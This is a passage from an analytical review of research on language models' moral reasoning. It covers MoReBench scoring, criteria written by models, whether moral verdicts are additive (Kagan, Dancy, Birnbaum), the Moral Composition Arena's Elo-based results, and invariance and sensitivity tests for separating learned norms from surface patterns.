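Their word for the overall result, "reversal", is also a little strong. Each experiment compared six models with lay people on five skills, which gave 30 comparisons. On the published stories, 13 comparisons significantly favoured a model and none favoured the lay people. On the new stories, five favoured the lay people, one favoured a model (Gemini, for naming further information), and 24 showed no significant difference. Most of the models' advantage disappeared, but only a few models fell clearly behind.

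### What else changed between the experiments

The models may have lost their advantage for reasons other than the irrelevant details. They had probably seen some of the published vignettes in training, such as the famous Heinz dilemma, in which a man's wife will die without a drug he cannot afford. A model can do well on that case by repeating what others have written about it. The new stories added the trains and barking dogs, but they were also unpublished, so the models had no earlier discussions of them to repeat.

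The assessors also differed between the two experiments. In the first, 69% lived in the United States or Canada, and in the second, 73% lived in the United Kingdom. Kilov and colleagues warn that assessors may have responded to differences in style between human and model answers. If British and North American readers react differently to a chatbot's style, that alone could shift the results.

The human answers are another weakness. Kilov and colleagues collected several lay answers to each story and used only the best one, but they used each model's first answer. This favoured the lay people in both experiments, so it does not by itself explain the change. But it left only 12 lay answers in each experiment, and if the second 12 happened to be better, every model's coefficient would fall. Better lay answers would not explain why Claude was about level with DeepSeek on the published stories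 but fell well behind it on the new ones.

The philosophers also did no better than the lay people on any of the five skills, although Kilov and colleagues had predicted that they would. Perhaps training in moral philosophy doesn't help much with cases like the theft of a pack of gum. Or perhaps the assessors, who were not philosophers, could not recognise better answers, in which case they may also have missed differences between models and people. The assessors agreed with one another only somewhat more than they would have by chance. On average, 72% to 73% of the assessors of a given comparison chose the more popular answer, compared with about 62% if ten assessors had chosen at random.

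The stories also include irrelevant details, such as that Ethan is bisexual and that Nguyen's dying grandmother has blue hair. A model that assumes people mention only what matters might list these details as relevant. That assumption is reasonable when a user describes a problem to a chatbot, but not when an AI agent searches through a company's emails. The experiment cannot distinguish a model that makes this assumption from one that is bad at recognising what matters.

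Even the new stories are fairly tidy. Most end with an explicit question, such as whether Carlos should tell his mother about the gum. One states that governments could use a company's facial recognition technology "to track political dissidents". Finding the moral question and the relevant facts in a raw stream of information could be much harder.

A better-controlled experiment would use two versions of each story, one with only the relevant facts and one with irrelevant details added, and have the same people assess the answers to both. Experiments on whether irrelevant details change a model's verdict come closer to this design, but they don't measure which facts the model found. The result is a good reason to distrust high scores on stories that contain only the relevant facts, but it is weak evidence about how much harder irrelevant details make a case.

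### Twenty-three criteria for each dilemma

Another way to test whether a model finds the relevant considerations is to write them down in advance. In *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy did this for 1,000 dilemmas in which either a person asks an AI for advice or the AI has to act. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria, about 23 per dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each list.

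In one dilemma, a climbing team is close to a Himalayan summit, where it could collect unique medical data. Alex, the most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. An answer gains three points for considering that Alex's symptoms could signal danger for the others, and two for considering the loss of grant funding if the team turns back. It loses three for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague.

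The score is the share of the total weight that an answer gets right:

$$s = 100 \times \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\,c_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, from −3 to +3, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise. The language model GPT-oss-120b decides whether an answer meets each criterion. It agreed with a human expert about as well as a second human expert did.

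Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models from 2025 on half the dilemmas. They scored both the final answers and the thinking traces, the text a reasoning model produces before it answers. The final answers averaged 72.3, ranging from 63.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 77.6 for the larger Qwen3 model. The traces averaged 55.0. The next table shows the average percentage of criteria the models satisfied in each category.

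| Category | Final answers | Thinking traces |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 68.9 | 52.7 |
| Clear reasoning | 72.1 | 53.6 |
| Logical integration of the considerations | 64.9 | 47.9 |
| Helpful outcome | 73.0 | 50.1 |
| Harmless outcome | 85.1 | 81.1 |

In a summary also titled *MoReBench*, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) conclude that models have learned to avoid harm but not to reason well, because they meet over 80% of the harmlessness criteria and fewer than half of the logical ones. This is true only of the traces. For closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, researchers usually see only a generated summary of the trace. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 32% of the criteria for identifying considerations in its trace and 72% in its final answer. The summary probably omitted many of the missing considerations, so the final answers better measure which considerations these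 models can identify.

Larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5-mini scored 75.6 for its final answers, against 73.2 for GPT-5, and the smaller version of GPT-oss also beat the larger one. In the Claude and Qwen3 families, the larger model had better final answers but the smaller one had better traces. Chiu and colleagues suggest that large models can skip steps that small models have to write out, and the judge can only give credit for what is written. Because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, they also published a second score, which multiplies the first by 1,000 and divides it by the average length in characters. This correction is harsh, since a perfect answer of 5,000 characters would get only 20 points.

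Chiu and colleagues had many of the dilemmas rewritten as longer versions with conflicting loyalties, legal risks, time pressure and incomplete information. The models scored slightly higher on these than on the short originals, 74.1 against 69.7 for final answers. The added facts were all relevant and each long version still ended with a choice between two options, so the text gave models more considerations to repeat. The comparison is rough because each version has its own criteria, but it suggests that having more relevant facts does not by itself make them harder to find.

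It is unclear whether 72.3 is a good score. Chiu and colleagues asked expert philosophers to write their best answers to 30 of the dilemmas. One group averaged 0.53, and another, which argued for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55. If these scores mean 53 and 55 out of 100, the philosophers did worse than every model. But the published formula counts a failed criterion as −1 instead of 0. On that scale, an average of 0.53 means that the answers met criteria carrying about 77% of the weight, which is close to the best models' results. The philosophers' answers were also shorter, at about 500 words, while the models' averaged nearly 5,000 characters. Either way, the scores do not show that models overlook more than philosophers would in an answer of the same length.

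### Asking models to write the criteria

Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that MoReBench makes models look worse than they are. (Lazar also worked on the experiment with the cluttered stories.) They point out that a good answer to a dilemma doesn't have to list every relevant consideration. A friend advising Ana might mention three and leave out ten others that the friend could easily have named. So they gave the models the philosophers' task of writing a list of criteria for judging answers to a dilemma. The same judge then checked how many of the human criteria each list covered.

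| Model | Human criteria covered by its list | Score for its open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models can identify most of the considerations that philosophers do, but leave some of them out of an open answer. This is plausible for the three strong models, but the small models' results cast doubt on it. Llama 3.2 3B has only about three billion adjustable values, and its open answers score 16.5 points below those of Claude Opus 4.6. On the lists, it is only 7.8 points behind, and Llama 3.1 8B does better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

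Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models have the moral knowledge but organise it poorly. But the measure may also be too easy. The prompt asked for at least 20 criteria that most good answers would satisfy, which encourages general ones. An item such as "considers the consequences for everyone affected" fits almost any dilemma, and a lenient judge could match it to several human criteria. Irrelevant items were not penalised, and GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma in one sample, while the human lists had about 23. Zhu and Lazar did not check how much of the coverage is generic, which one could do by scoring a list that a model wrote for a different dilemma. If a list about a climbing expedition covered 60% of the criteria for a dilemma about a therapist, only coverage above 60% would show that a model had found the facts of the particular case.

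In 100 dilemmas, the researchers counted 5,748 considerations that appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 that appeared only in the human lists, a ratio of 2.26. They had chosen dilemmas where the human lists had the most unmatched content, which should have favoured the humans. But 2,559 of the models' extra items concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as whether an answer connects its reasoning to its conclusion, and another 829 concerned uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective. Without those two categories, the ratio falls to about 1.4. The humans had slightly more unmatched items on consequences, harms and benefits, with 917 against the models' 878.

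In one of their dilemmas, a music journalist must decide whether to write an admiring article about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosopher's list included the points that the other band members may be blameless and that another journalist may write the article if this one refuses. Only GPT-5.4's list included the journalist's bias as a lifelong fan and the ongoing investigation. All four points depend on the details of the case, so the models' lists are not merely generic.

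### Are the human criteria too specific?

Zhu and Lazar also object that many of the human criteria are unfair. MoReBench's instructions called for criteria that most good answers would meet. Yet one criterion, for a case about a person reluctant to take medication, requires the answer to describe the bad precedent of making a habit of ignoring a therapist's advice. A thoughtful answer could easily leave that out. The instructions partly caused this problem, because they also called for each criterion to be "highly specific" to the case.

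Zhu and Lazar also paired human and model criteria that made the same or nearly the same point, and applied both to the same answers. The answers met the models' version 89.4% of the time and the human version 81.4%. In one case, a student wants to keep a German shepherd in a college dormitory. One answer failed the human criterion, which required it to assess "honestly" whether a small room is suitable and humane for a large, active dog. It passed GPT-5.4's criterion, which required it only to consider the dog's welfare and whether the dormitory is suitable.

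Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 review all 11,450 human criteria for the public dilemmas and rewrite those that were too specific, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the changes. This altered 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3. Almost all of the increase came from the altered criteria. The three strong models they examined most closely satisfied 58.5% of these before the rewriting and 96.3% afterwards.

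Part of the original shortfall therefore came from the wording of the criteria, which partly measured whether a model happened to think of the same points as one philosopher. The rewritten criteria mostly measure whether the model kept to the subject. For example, a criterion that required mentioning a bad precedent now requires addressing the therapist's recommendation and the person's reasons for hesitating, which are the subject of the dilemma. We learn little about an answer from a criterion that nearly every answer meets. Under the rewritten criteria, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. The original criteria had hardly separated the two either, at 69.7 and 70.2.

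Chiu and colleagues found that the open-ended answers of 2025 models leave out much of what philosophers consider important, but this doesn't show that the models could not find it. Zhu and Lazar found that 2026 models can name most of it when asked for a list, but their method cannot measure how much of a list comes from the facts of the case and how much would fit any case.

Neither result contradicts the experiment with the cluttered stories, because MoReBench's dilemmas contain little irrelevant detail. Chiu and colleagues' instructions for generating the longer versions called for three paragraphs, the last containing only a question with two possible answers. A model that reads such a text does not have to notice that there is a moral problem, and can treat nearly every sentence as relevant. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge this limit, writing that a model could do well at writing criteria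 and still fail in "messier settings where it must discern what matters for itself".

The tasks also differ in how much they reward leaving out irrelevant details. Kilov and colleagues allowed only five features, so a respondent who used one on the weather had four left for facts about the children, whereas a list of 36 criteria has room for both. Giving GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the twelve cluttered stories, with the same five-feature limit, would directly test whether newer models still have the weakness Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed.

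## Do models judge a whole case by combining judgments of its parts?

When researchers describe a person by two separate acts, a model's judgment of the person follows closely from its judgments of the acts. But it doesn't seem to be a simple sum of them, because a heroic act counts for more in combination than its rating alone would suggest. This evidence comes from a large 2026 experiment and doesn't extend to cases like Ana's, where the considerations conflict over a single act. Philosophers disagree about whether verdicts in such cases are sums.

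### Are verdicts sums?

The simplest view is that they are. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, writes it as a weighted sum, in which an act is permissible if and only if

$$\sum_i w_i x_i > 0$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if morally relevant fact $i$ holds and −1 if it doesn't. The weight $w_i$ is positive if the fact counts for the act and negative if it counts against it. Each weight stays the same whatever else is true. If Ana's promise gives her a reason of 25 units not to spend the money on medicine, it would still weigh 25 units if her son were healthy. On this view, a model could learn the weights from short acts and then would need only arithmetic to judge a whole case.

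Kagan (1988) argued in *The additive fallacy* that philosophers often assume something like this without noticing. A famous example is an argument by James Rachels, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* summarises. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. Since the only difference is that Smith kills and Jones lets die, he concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

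That follows only if a factor that matters in one case makes a difference in every case, as it would if each factor added a fixed amount. Kagan objected that the killing may seem far worse in another pair of cases that also differ only in this way. By Rachels's reasoning, that pair would prove that the difference does matter. Kagan also asked why the factors should add up rather than, say, multiply. A factor that doubles the weight of the others makes no difference when their combined weight is zero.

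Frances Kamm sees a difference even between Smith and Jones. According to a newer version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that brought the child back to life. Researchers who change one detail of a story to test whether a model responds to it run the same risk as Rachels, because a detail that makes no difference to one verdict may decide another.

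Jonathan Dancy holds that a fact's weight as a reason can vary from case to case. On his view, called holism about reasons, any fact that is a reason for an act in one case could be no reason in another, or a reason against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark's being funny is often a reason to make it. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason at all, rather than a reason that the offence outweighs. If the mood is too sombre, the humour may count for more than usual.

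The offence and the mood are modifiers, like Ben's remark at the party. Ross thought a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else counts for more, whereas Dancy thinks modifiers could affect any reason. The quiet child in the cannonballing stories fits Dancy's view, because her quietness matters only under one version of the rule.

Holism's critics reply that morality could still follow rules even if holism is true, because a limited number of reasons and modifiers could work in regular ways. On one reading, Kant held that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act when that happiness is compatible with the moral law and counts for nothing otherwise. The force of happiness then varies according to a strict rule. Dancy answered that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents".

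He does allow that some facts have a default status. If pain is not bad in some case, something must explain why, but when it is bad, no explanation is needed. "Lying is wrong" could be true in the same way, with exceptions such as a game in which deception is part of the fun. Default reasons and a list of modifiers would keep morality governed by rules, though more complicated ones than addition.

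### Patterns that no sum can produce

Some quite simple patterns defeat any weighted sum. Keeling borrows an example from John Horty, in which heat alone is a reason not to go running, and so is rain. When it is hot and raining, though, the rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose that a run is then fine, as it is when there is neither heat nor rain. If $w_1$ is the weight of heat and $w_2$ the weight of rain, the sum must be positive in both of these cases:

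$$w_1 + w_2 > 0, \qquad -w_1 - w_2 > 0$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $0 > 0$, so no weights can satisfy both. A defender of addition can reply that heat and rain matter only because they make the runner uncomfortable, and that only basic reasons like discomfort should be added. But then a model has to work out how uncomfortable the runner will be before it can add anything, and it can't do that from separate judgments about heat and rain.

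Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, pushes this kind of defence much further. On a view inspired by Kant, happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one, so it seems to have no fixed value to add. Brown divides the situation differently. If $G$ means that the person is virtuous and $H$ that the person is happy, then

$$v(G \text{ and } H) = v(G) + v(\text{if } G \text{ then } H)$$

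where $v$ is the value of whatever is in the brackets. With parts like "if this person is virtuous, then this person is happy", almost any set of judgments about whole situations can be written as a sum. The price is that such a part never occurs by itself, so nobody has any practical use for its separate value. It follows that researchers can test whether a model adds only if they first measure each part alone and then keep its value fixed.

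If verdicts are sums, a model that judges the parts accurately can get a complex case wrong only by missing a consideration, giving it the wrong weight or adding incorrectly. If holism is right, a model could judge every part correctly in isolation and still reach a bad verdict, because a part can count differently in the whole case than it does alone. A model could still learn a limited set of modifiers from examples, but if Dancy is right, there may be no complete list to learn.

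### How people combine wrongs

Psychologists have tested how people combine such judgments. Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, had 81 students rate 16 wrongs on a nine-point scale, where lower numbers are worse. Keeping a dime found in a telephone booth averaged 8.79, pocketing the tip a previous customer had left for the waitress averaged 4.85, and poisoning a neighbour's dog because it barks averaged 1.95. Other students, 100 in one experiment and 38 in another, then rated pairs of these acts.

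A weighted average of the two single ratings predicted the pair ratings very well, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.95. Birnbaum still rejected averaging, because replacing a mild wrong with a worse one lowered the pair's rating less when the other act was already very bad. In the larger experiment, 85 of the 100 students showed this pattern. If people averaged with fixed weights, the replacement would lower the rating by the same amount whatever the other act was.

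The ratings were closer to the worse act than an average would be. Birnbaum described this with an extra term for the gap between the two acts:

$$\text{rating} = w s_1 + (1-w) s_2 + \omega\,\frac{|s_1 - s_2|}{s_1 + s_2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the ratings of the single acts and $w$ allows for their order. The constant $\omega$ came out at −2.61 and −2.32 in the two experiments, so a wider gap pulls the rating further below the average. Averaging alone left more than twice as much squared error. The pattern survived when Birnbaum dropped the two gravest acts, and when he relabelled the scale to leave more room for serious wrongs, so it did not arise just because students had run out of low numbers.

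Grave wrongs may get more weight because they call for action, such as punishment. They are also rarer, so they may tell people more about the wrongdoer. Birnbaum preferred the explanation that people have a more precise idea of how bad a grave act is than of how bad a mild one is.

All 16 acts were wrongs, whereas Riskey and Birnbaum (1974) studied judgments of people who had done both good and bad things. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise the 1974 result as showing that the worst deed dominates and good deeds only partly compensate for it. After reviewing what they call limited research, Landy and Adriazola (2026) similarly propose in *The what, how, and why of moral character judgments* that people average everything they know about someone's character but give negative information more weight.

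Averaging and adding can differ sharply when the number of acts varies. Someone who poisons a dog and keeps a dime has done more wrong in total than someone who only poisons a dog, but the average wrongness of their acts is lower. When every case has exactly two acts, the average is half the sum, so both rules rank the cases in the same order. Experiments that use only pairs therefore cannot distinguish adding from averaging, though they can show that people or models do neither.

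### The Moral Composition Arena

Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on language models. In their Moral Composition Arena, a model first judges acts one at a time and then judges people who have each done two of them. They took 149 acts from published psychology studies, added 80 extreme ones, and rewrote each to describe a person, usually beginning with "A person who". A language model sorted the 229 acts into five levels, from −2 for extreme wrongs to +2 for extreme virtues. Three people also labelled the acts independently, and their median label matched the model's for 90.4% of the acts.

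In May 2026, ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the acts in pairs. For each pair, the model had to choose which of two people is morally better. Each model made about 1,713 choices.

Zhang and colleagues converted the choices into ratings with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rank players. Every act starts at 1,000 points. When act $i$ meets act $j$, the system calculates its chance of winning from the current ratings $R$, then updates its rating:

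$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}, \qquad R_i' = R_i + 32\,(S_i - p_i)$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If both acts have 1,000 points, each has an even chance of winning, so the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. An act with 1,200 points has a 76% chance of beating one with 1,000, so it gains about 8 points if it wins but drops about 24 if it loses.

For the next stage, Zhang and colleagues drew 20 acts, one for each combination of five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) and the four levels other than neutral. They paired each act with every act from a different foundation, which gave 160 profiles, each describing a person who had done both acts. Each model compared 1,200 pairs of profiles, and they used the same formula to turn these choices into a rating for each profile. The two stages together produced 29,134 choices.

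Unlike the Dilemmas and the Anecdotes, the two stages share the same judge, question and answer options, and only the number of acts changes.

To find out how well the single acts predict the profiles, Zhang and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model:

$$E_{\text{profile}} = \beta\,(E_1 + E_2) + \alpha + \varepsilon$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the ratings of the two acts, $\beta$ is the slope, $\alpha$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the line fails to predict. On average, the summed ratings explained 73% of the variance in the profile ratings, ranging from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash. The average slope was 0.862, so a profile whose acts had 100 more points in total got about 86 more points itself.

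Part of the shortfall from 1 comes from the rating method. Zhang and colleagues simulated a judge that always added, and the method gave it a slope of 0.973. Correcting for this raised the models' average slope to 0.889, but every model's slope was still below 1. Unlike the simulated judge, real models sometimes choose at random, which makes the act ratings less accurate and also tends to flatten the slope.

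### Why explaining 73% does not prove addition

Birnbaum had pointed out that any rule under which each act makes a difference will produce a high correlation with the sum. The Arena's own grid shows how weak a test this is. Suppose a judge ignores the better act in every profile and goes only by the worse one. If the four levels have the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, the judge's ratings have a variance of 1.73, the sums have a variance of 5, and the covariance between them is 2.5. The share of variance that the sum explains is then

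$$R^2 = \frac{2.5^2}{1.73 \times 5} = 0.72$$

So a judge that never added up the acts would score almost the same as the models did. A better test is to compare profiles whose acts add up to the same total and see whether they get the same rating.

Zhang and colleagues used two groups of profiles. One group combines an extreme virtue, such as pulling a stranger and an infant from a burning vehicle, with a minor wrong, such as having drinks during work hours without the boss knowing. The other combines two minor virtues, such as giving a homeless person a spare sandwich and enforcing a rule.

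| Profile | Average sum of the two act ratings | Average profile rating |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme virtue and minor wrong | 2119.0 | 1098.4 |
| Two minor virtues | 2120.1 | 1063.4 |

The sums are nearly equal, but the profiles with an extreme virtue rated 35.0 points higher (95% confidence interval 24.5 to 43.0). All ten models showed this difference, which Zhang and colleagues call an extremity premium. In the Elo formula, a 35-point lead means a 55% chance of winning. The real preference may be stronger, because each profile appeared in only 15 comparisons, too few for the ratings to spread out fully.

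Extreme wrongs also seem to carry extra weight. Profiles with two minor wrongs received higher ratings than profiles with an extreme wrong and a minor virtue, although the sums in that comparison were less closely matched. This doesn't quite match the pattern that Riskey and Birnbaum found in people. A judge who rated people mainly by their worst deed would prefer the person with two minor virtues, who has done nothing wrong.

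### Is the premium real?

Zhang and colleagues checked the premium in several ways. It was 36.9 points when they regrouped the profiles by the human labels, 40.1 when they compared only profiles whose sums differed by at most 20 points, and 35.4 when they replaced the straight line with a flexible curve. It stayed positive for all ten models in each of these three checks. Llama-3.1-8B, an older and much smaller model, had a premium of 38.0.

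These checks all use the same 20 acts, and the confidence intervals don't account for how the results might differ with other acts. Some of the labels are also odd. The "minor wrongs" include a college president singing a rival school's fight song at a pep rally, and the "minor virtues" include volunteering to treat highly contagious patients during a deadly epidemic, which many people would call heroic.

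A more serious difficulty is that an Elo rating reflects how often an act wins, which may be a poor guide to how good or bad the act is. Singing the fight song would presumably lose to almost any kind act, so it could get a low rating despite being nearly harmless. Similarly, rescuing a family from a fire may be far better than giving away a sandwich, but both beat every wrong, so their ratings may be too close together. A model that simply added the acts' true values would then favour the rescuer who sang the song, which would look like an extremity premium.

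Zhang and colleagues dealt with part of this problem. In 24 of the 200 combinations of a model and an act, the act had won or lost every comparison, so its rating probably understated how extreme it was. When they excluded the profiles containing those acts, the premium rose to 42.6. But other ratings could also be too close together, and the flexible curve doesn't correct for this because it adjusts the total, not the values of individual acts.

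A different test would avoid the problem. If a model adds up fixed values for each person's acts, and it prefers someone who did X and Z to someone who did Y and Z, it should also prefer someone who did X and W to someone who did Y and W. If the preference reliably reversed, the model could not be adding fixed values. This test needs comparisons between people who have one act in common, which Zhang and colleagues excluded.

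The answer format may also exaggerate the premium. A model that considers two people almost equal still has to choose one, and if it always chooses the more heroic person in these cases, a tiny preference can look like a large one. Allowing ties, or asking for a rating on a scale as Birnbaum did, would show how large the preference is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one wording and that it excluded ties and graded ratings. The order of the options is a smaller worry, because it was random and the models chose the first person in 51.3% of the profile comparisons.

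### Departing from addition is not an error

The premium, if it is real, does not show that the models judge badly. Addition is only one theory of how moral considerations combine, and people don't combine them that way either. The premium may also be reasonable, because someone who suffers burns to save strangers perhaps reveals more about their character than two small kindnesses could, and having a drink during work hours does little to change that.

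Zhang and colleagues compared the models with 25 people on ten pairs of profiles. In five pairs, one profile had a much higher sum, such as two extreme virtues against two minor ones. For these pairs, 91.2% of people's choices were for the profile that the models rated higher. The other five pairs set an extreme virtue and a minor wrong against two minor virtues with nearly the same sum. For those, people agreed with the models only 62.4% of the time, with a confidence interval of 48.8% to 76.0%, which includes 50%.

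On each of those five divisive pairs, all ten models rated the same profile higher. The models look much more uniform than people, but the comparison is uneven. Each person chose only once per pair, while a model's rating summarises many choices, which averages out some of its inconsistency.

The models also deviated from an additive rule in similar ways. When one model rated a profile higher or lower than its fitted line predicted, the others tended to deviate in the same direction, with an average correlation of 0.565. Either a shared rule for combining judgments or a shared distortion in the ratings of individual acts would produce this pattern. Even a perfect fit would not show that a model judges each act first and then combines the results, because it might judge the whole description directly and give ratings that happen to fit.

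### Two separate acts and one conflict

The most important limit of the Arena is that it tests how models sum up what a person has done, which is different from resolving a conflict over a single act. The acts in a profile are unrelated. Drinking during work hours doesn't make the rescue any less brave. But in Ana's case, buying the medicine also broke the promise. An Arena question about Ana would be closer to asking what sort of person she is, given that she failed to repay Ben and later lied to him.

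The profiles also contain no modifiers (facts that change the force of other facts), because Zhang and colleagues joined the acts without adding any context. Dancy's argument depends on modifiers, so a result close to addition in the Arena is hardly evidence against him.

*Individual Differences in Information Integration During Moral Judgment* (Forsyth, 1985) reports an experiment on people that is closer to Ana's problem. Participants judged someone who kept or broke a moral norm and thereby caused a mildly or extremely good or bad result. Forsyth grouped the participants by ethical outlook. An averaging model with unequal weights fitted the judgments of two of the groups. Keeping the norm counted for less when the result was extremely bad.

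A similar experiment on models could use four versions of a simpler story, in which Ana either repays Ben or doesn't, and Ben either has or hasn't released her from the debt in writing. The model would rate her conduct in each version on a scale. Suppose that failing to repay lowers the rating by 25 points when Ben has not released her. A model that adds its judgments of the parts would also subtract 25 points when he has released her. Unlike in the Arena, adding would be a mistake here, because Ana no longer owes Ben anything and not repaying him shouldn't lower the rating.

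## Which tests separate a learned norm from a surface pattern?

No single test separates a learned norm from a surface pattern, but an invariance test and a sensitivity test together come close if the cases are unfamiliar and the answer format varies. An invariance test changes only morally irrelevant features and checks whether the verdict stays the same. A sensitivity test changes a morally decisive feature, such as whether a lender has forgiven a debt, and checks whether the verdict changes. Most of the large experiments so far have tested only invariance. They found that models from 2024 and 2025 gave fairly stable verdicts after small edits to a story, but often changed their verdicts when the wording of the question or the answer format changed.

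### Why accuracy cannot decide

A model that calls "not repaying a loan" wrong gets the same score whether its answer depends on the debt or on the words "not repaying". *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, Nature, 2026) starts from this problem. Accuracy measures only what the paper calls moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs for whatever reason. The paper distinguishes this from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations.

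The terms "competence" and "performance" come from the linguist Noam Chomsky, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Competence is what speakers know about their language, and performance is how they use it. Performance can fall short of competence, as when a tired speaker makes mistakes. Language models raise the opposite concern, that good performance may hide a lack of competence.

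Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) traces it to the models' architecture, which does not guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to express. Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman found an example in 2022. With a new prompt, a model was more accurate than humans on part of the ETHICS benchmark, but slight changes to the examples could reverse its answers.

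Some philosophers say that only agents who can feel concern for others and take responsibility for what they do are morally competent. No test of a model's verdicts could establish that it has these capacities. Haas and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires only that the right considerations produce the output, and experiments can at least partly check this.

### Cases that nobody has discussed

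Models may repeat published discussions of famous dilemmas, so Haas and colleagues want new cases designed so that the familiar answer is wrong. Their example involves artificial insemination. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, describes it as "a father becoming his own half-brother". Presumably a couple has a child with sperm donated by the husband's father, which makes the husband both the child's legal father and genetic half-brother.

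Nobody in this case has sex with a relative, and the mother and the donor are not related by blood, so the usual objections to incest don't apply. But the arrangement sounds like incest, which almost everything written on the subject condemns. A model that rejects it as incest has probably reacted to the words for family members. A model could also reject it for a better reason, such as the difficulty of explaining the family to the child, so researchers have to check the model's reason as well as its verdict.

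Such a case is useful only while it is new to the model. Models trained after February 2026 may have learned both the insemination case and its answer from the Nature paper, so researchers need a steady supply of unpublished cases.

Recent material is a partial substitute. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used Reddit posts from January to March 2025 to reduce the overlap with training data. A model is unlikely to have memorised the verdict on a post written after its training. However, it has probably learned from hundreds of older posts how readers usually judge a quarrel about a wedding invitation, and a new post may describe much the same quarrel.

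### Why one kind of test is not enough

Suppose Ana hasn't repaid Ben, and the story involves no sick child and no lie. The table below shows how three hypothetical models would judge five versions of this story. One always answers "wrong". Another answers "not wrong" whenever the text contains the word "cancelled". The third has learned the norm about debts.

| Version | Right answer | Always "wrong" | Looks for "cancelled" | Has learned the norm |
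|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has not repaid Ben | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| … and it rained all week | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| … and Ben cancelled his gym membership | wrong | wrong | not wrong | wrong |
| … because Ben cancelled the debt | not wrong | wrong | not wrong | not wrong |
| … because Ben wrote that she owed him nothing | not wrong | wrong | wrong | not wrong |

The model that always answers "wrong" and the model that looks for "cancelled" both get three of the five right. The rain and the gym membership are invariance tests, and the model with only one answer passes both. The model that looks for "cancelled" passes the rain test and the sensitivity test in which Ben cancels the debt. It fails the gym membership test, where the word is morally irrelevant, and the last version, which expresses the moral point in other words. Adding a sentence about the weather is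 therefore a weak invariance test. A stronger one reuses words that would matter in another context.

One can combine the two kinds of test in a single number:

$$D = f_{\text{decisive}} - f_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

Here $f_{\text{decisive}}$ is the share of decisive changes that alter the model's verdict in the right direction, and $f_{\text{irrelevant}}$ is the share of irrelevant changes that alter it at all. The model that always answers "wrong" scores $0 - 0 = 0$. The model that looks for the word "cancelled" reacts to one of the two decisive changes and one of the two irrelevant ones, so it scores $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. The model that has learned the norm scores $1 - 0 = 1$.

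Even a score of 1 on a few stories doesn't prove that a model has learned the norm, because it might be matching a longer list of key phrases. This explanation becomes less plausible as the changes to the stories become more varied, because the list would have to be longer.

Haas and colleagues similarly propose that researchers vary many details in each question, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday.

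Sensitivity tests are harder to write than invariance tests because the researcher must know which fact decides the verdict. In Ana's full story, the medicine may already justify what she did, so a model that accounts for Ben's release correctly could still give the same verdict with or without it. Researchers can avoid this problem by using stories in which only one fact could decide the verdict, or by asking for a rating instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

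### Changing one feature of a harm at a time

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, built a sensitivity test with ratings. They began with a diagram of what causes what in a dilemma, had GPT-4 fill in the details, and joined the pieces into stories. Three features vary independently:

- The harm is either a means to a good result or a side effect of it.
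- The harm is either avoidable or would have happened anyway.
- The main character either causes the harm or fails to prevent it.

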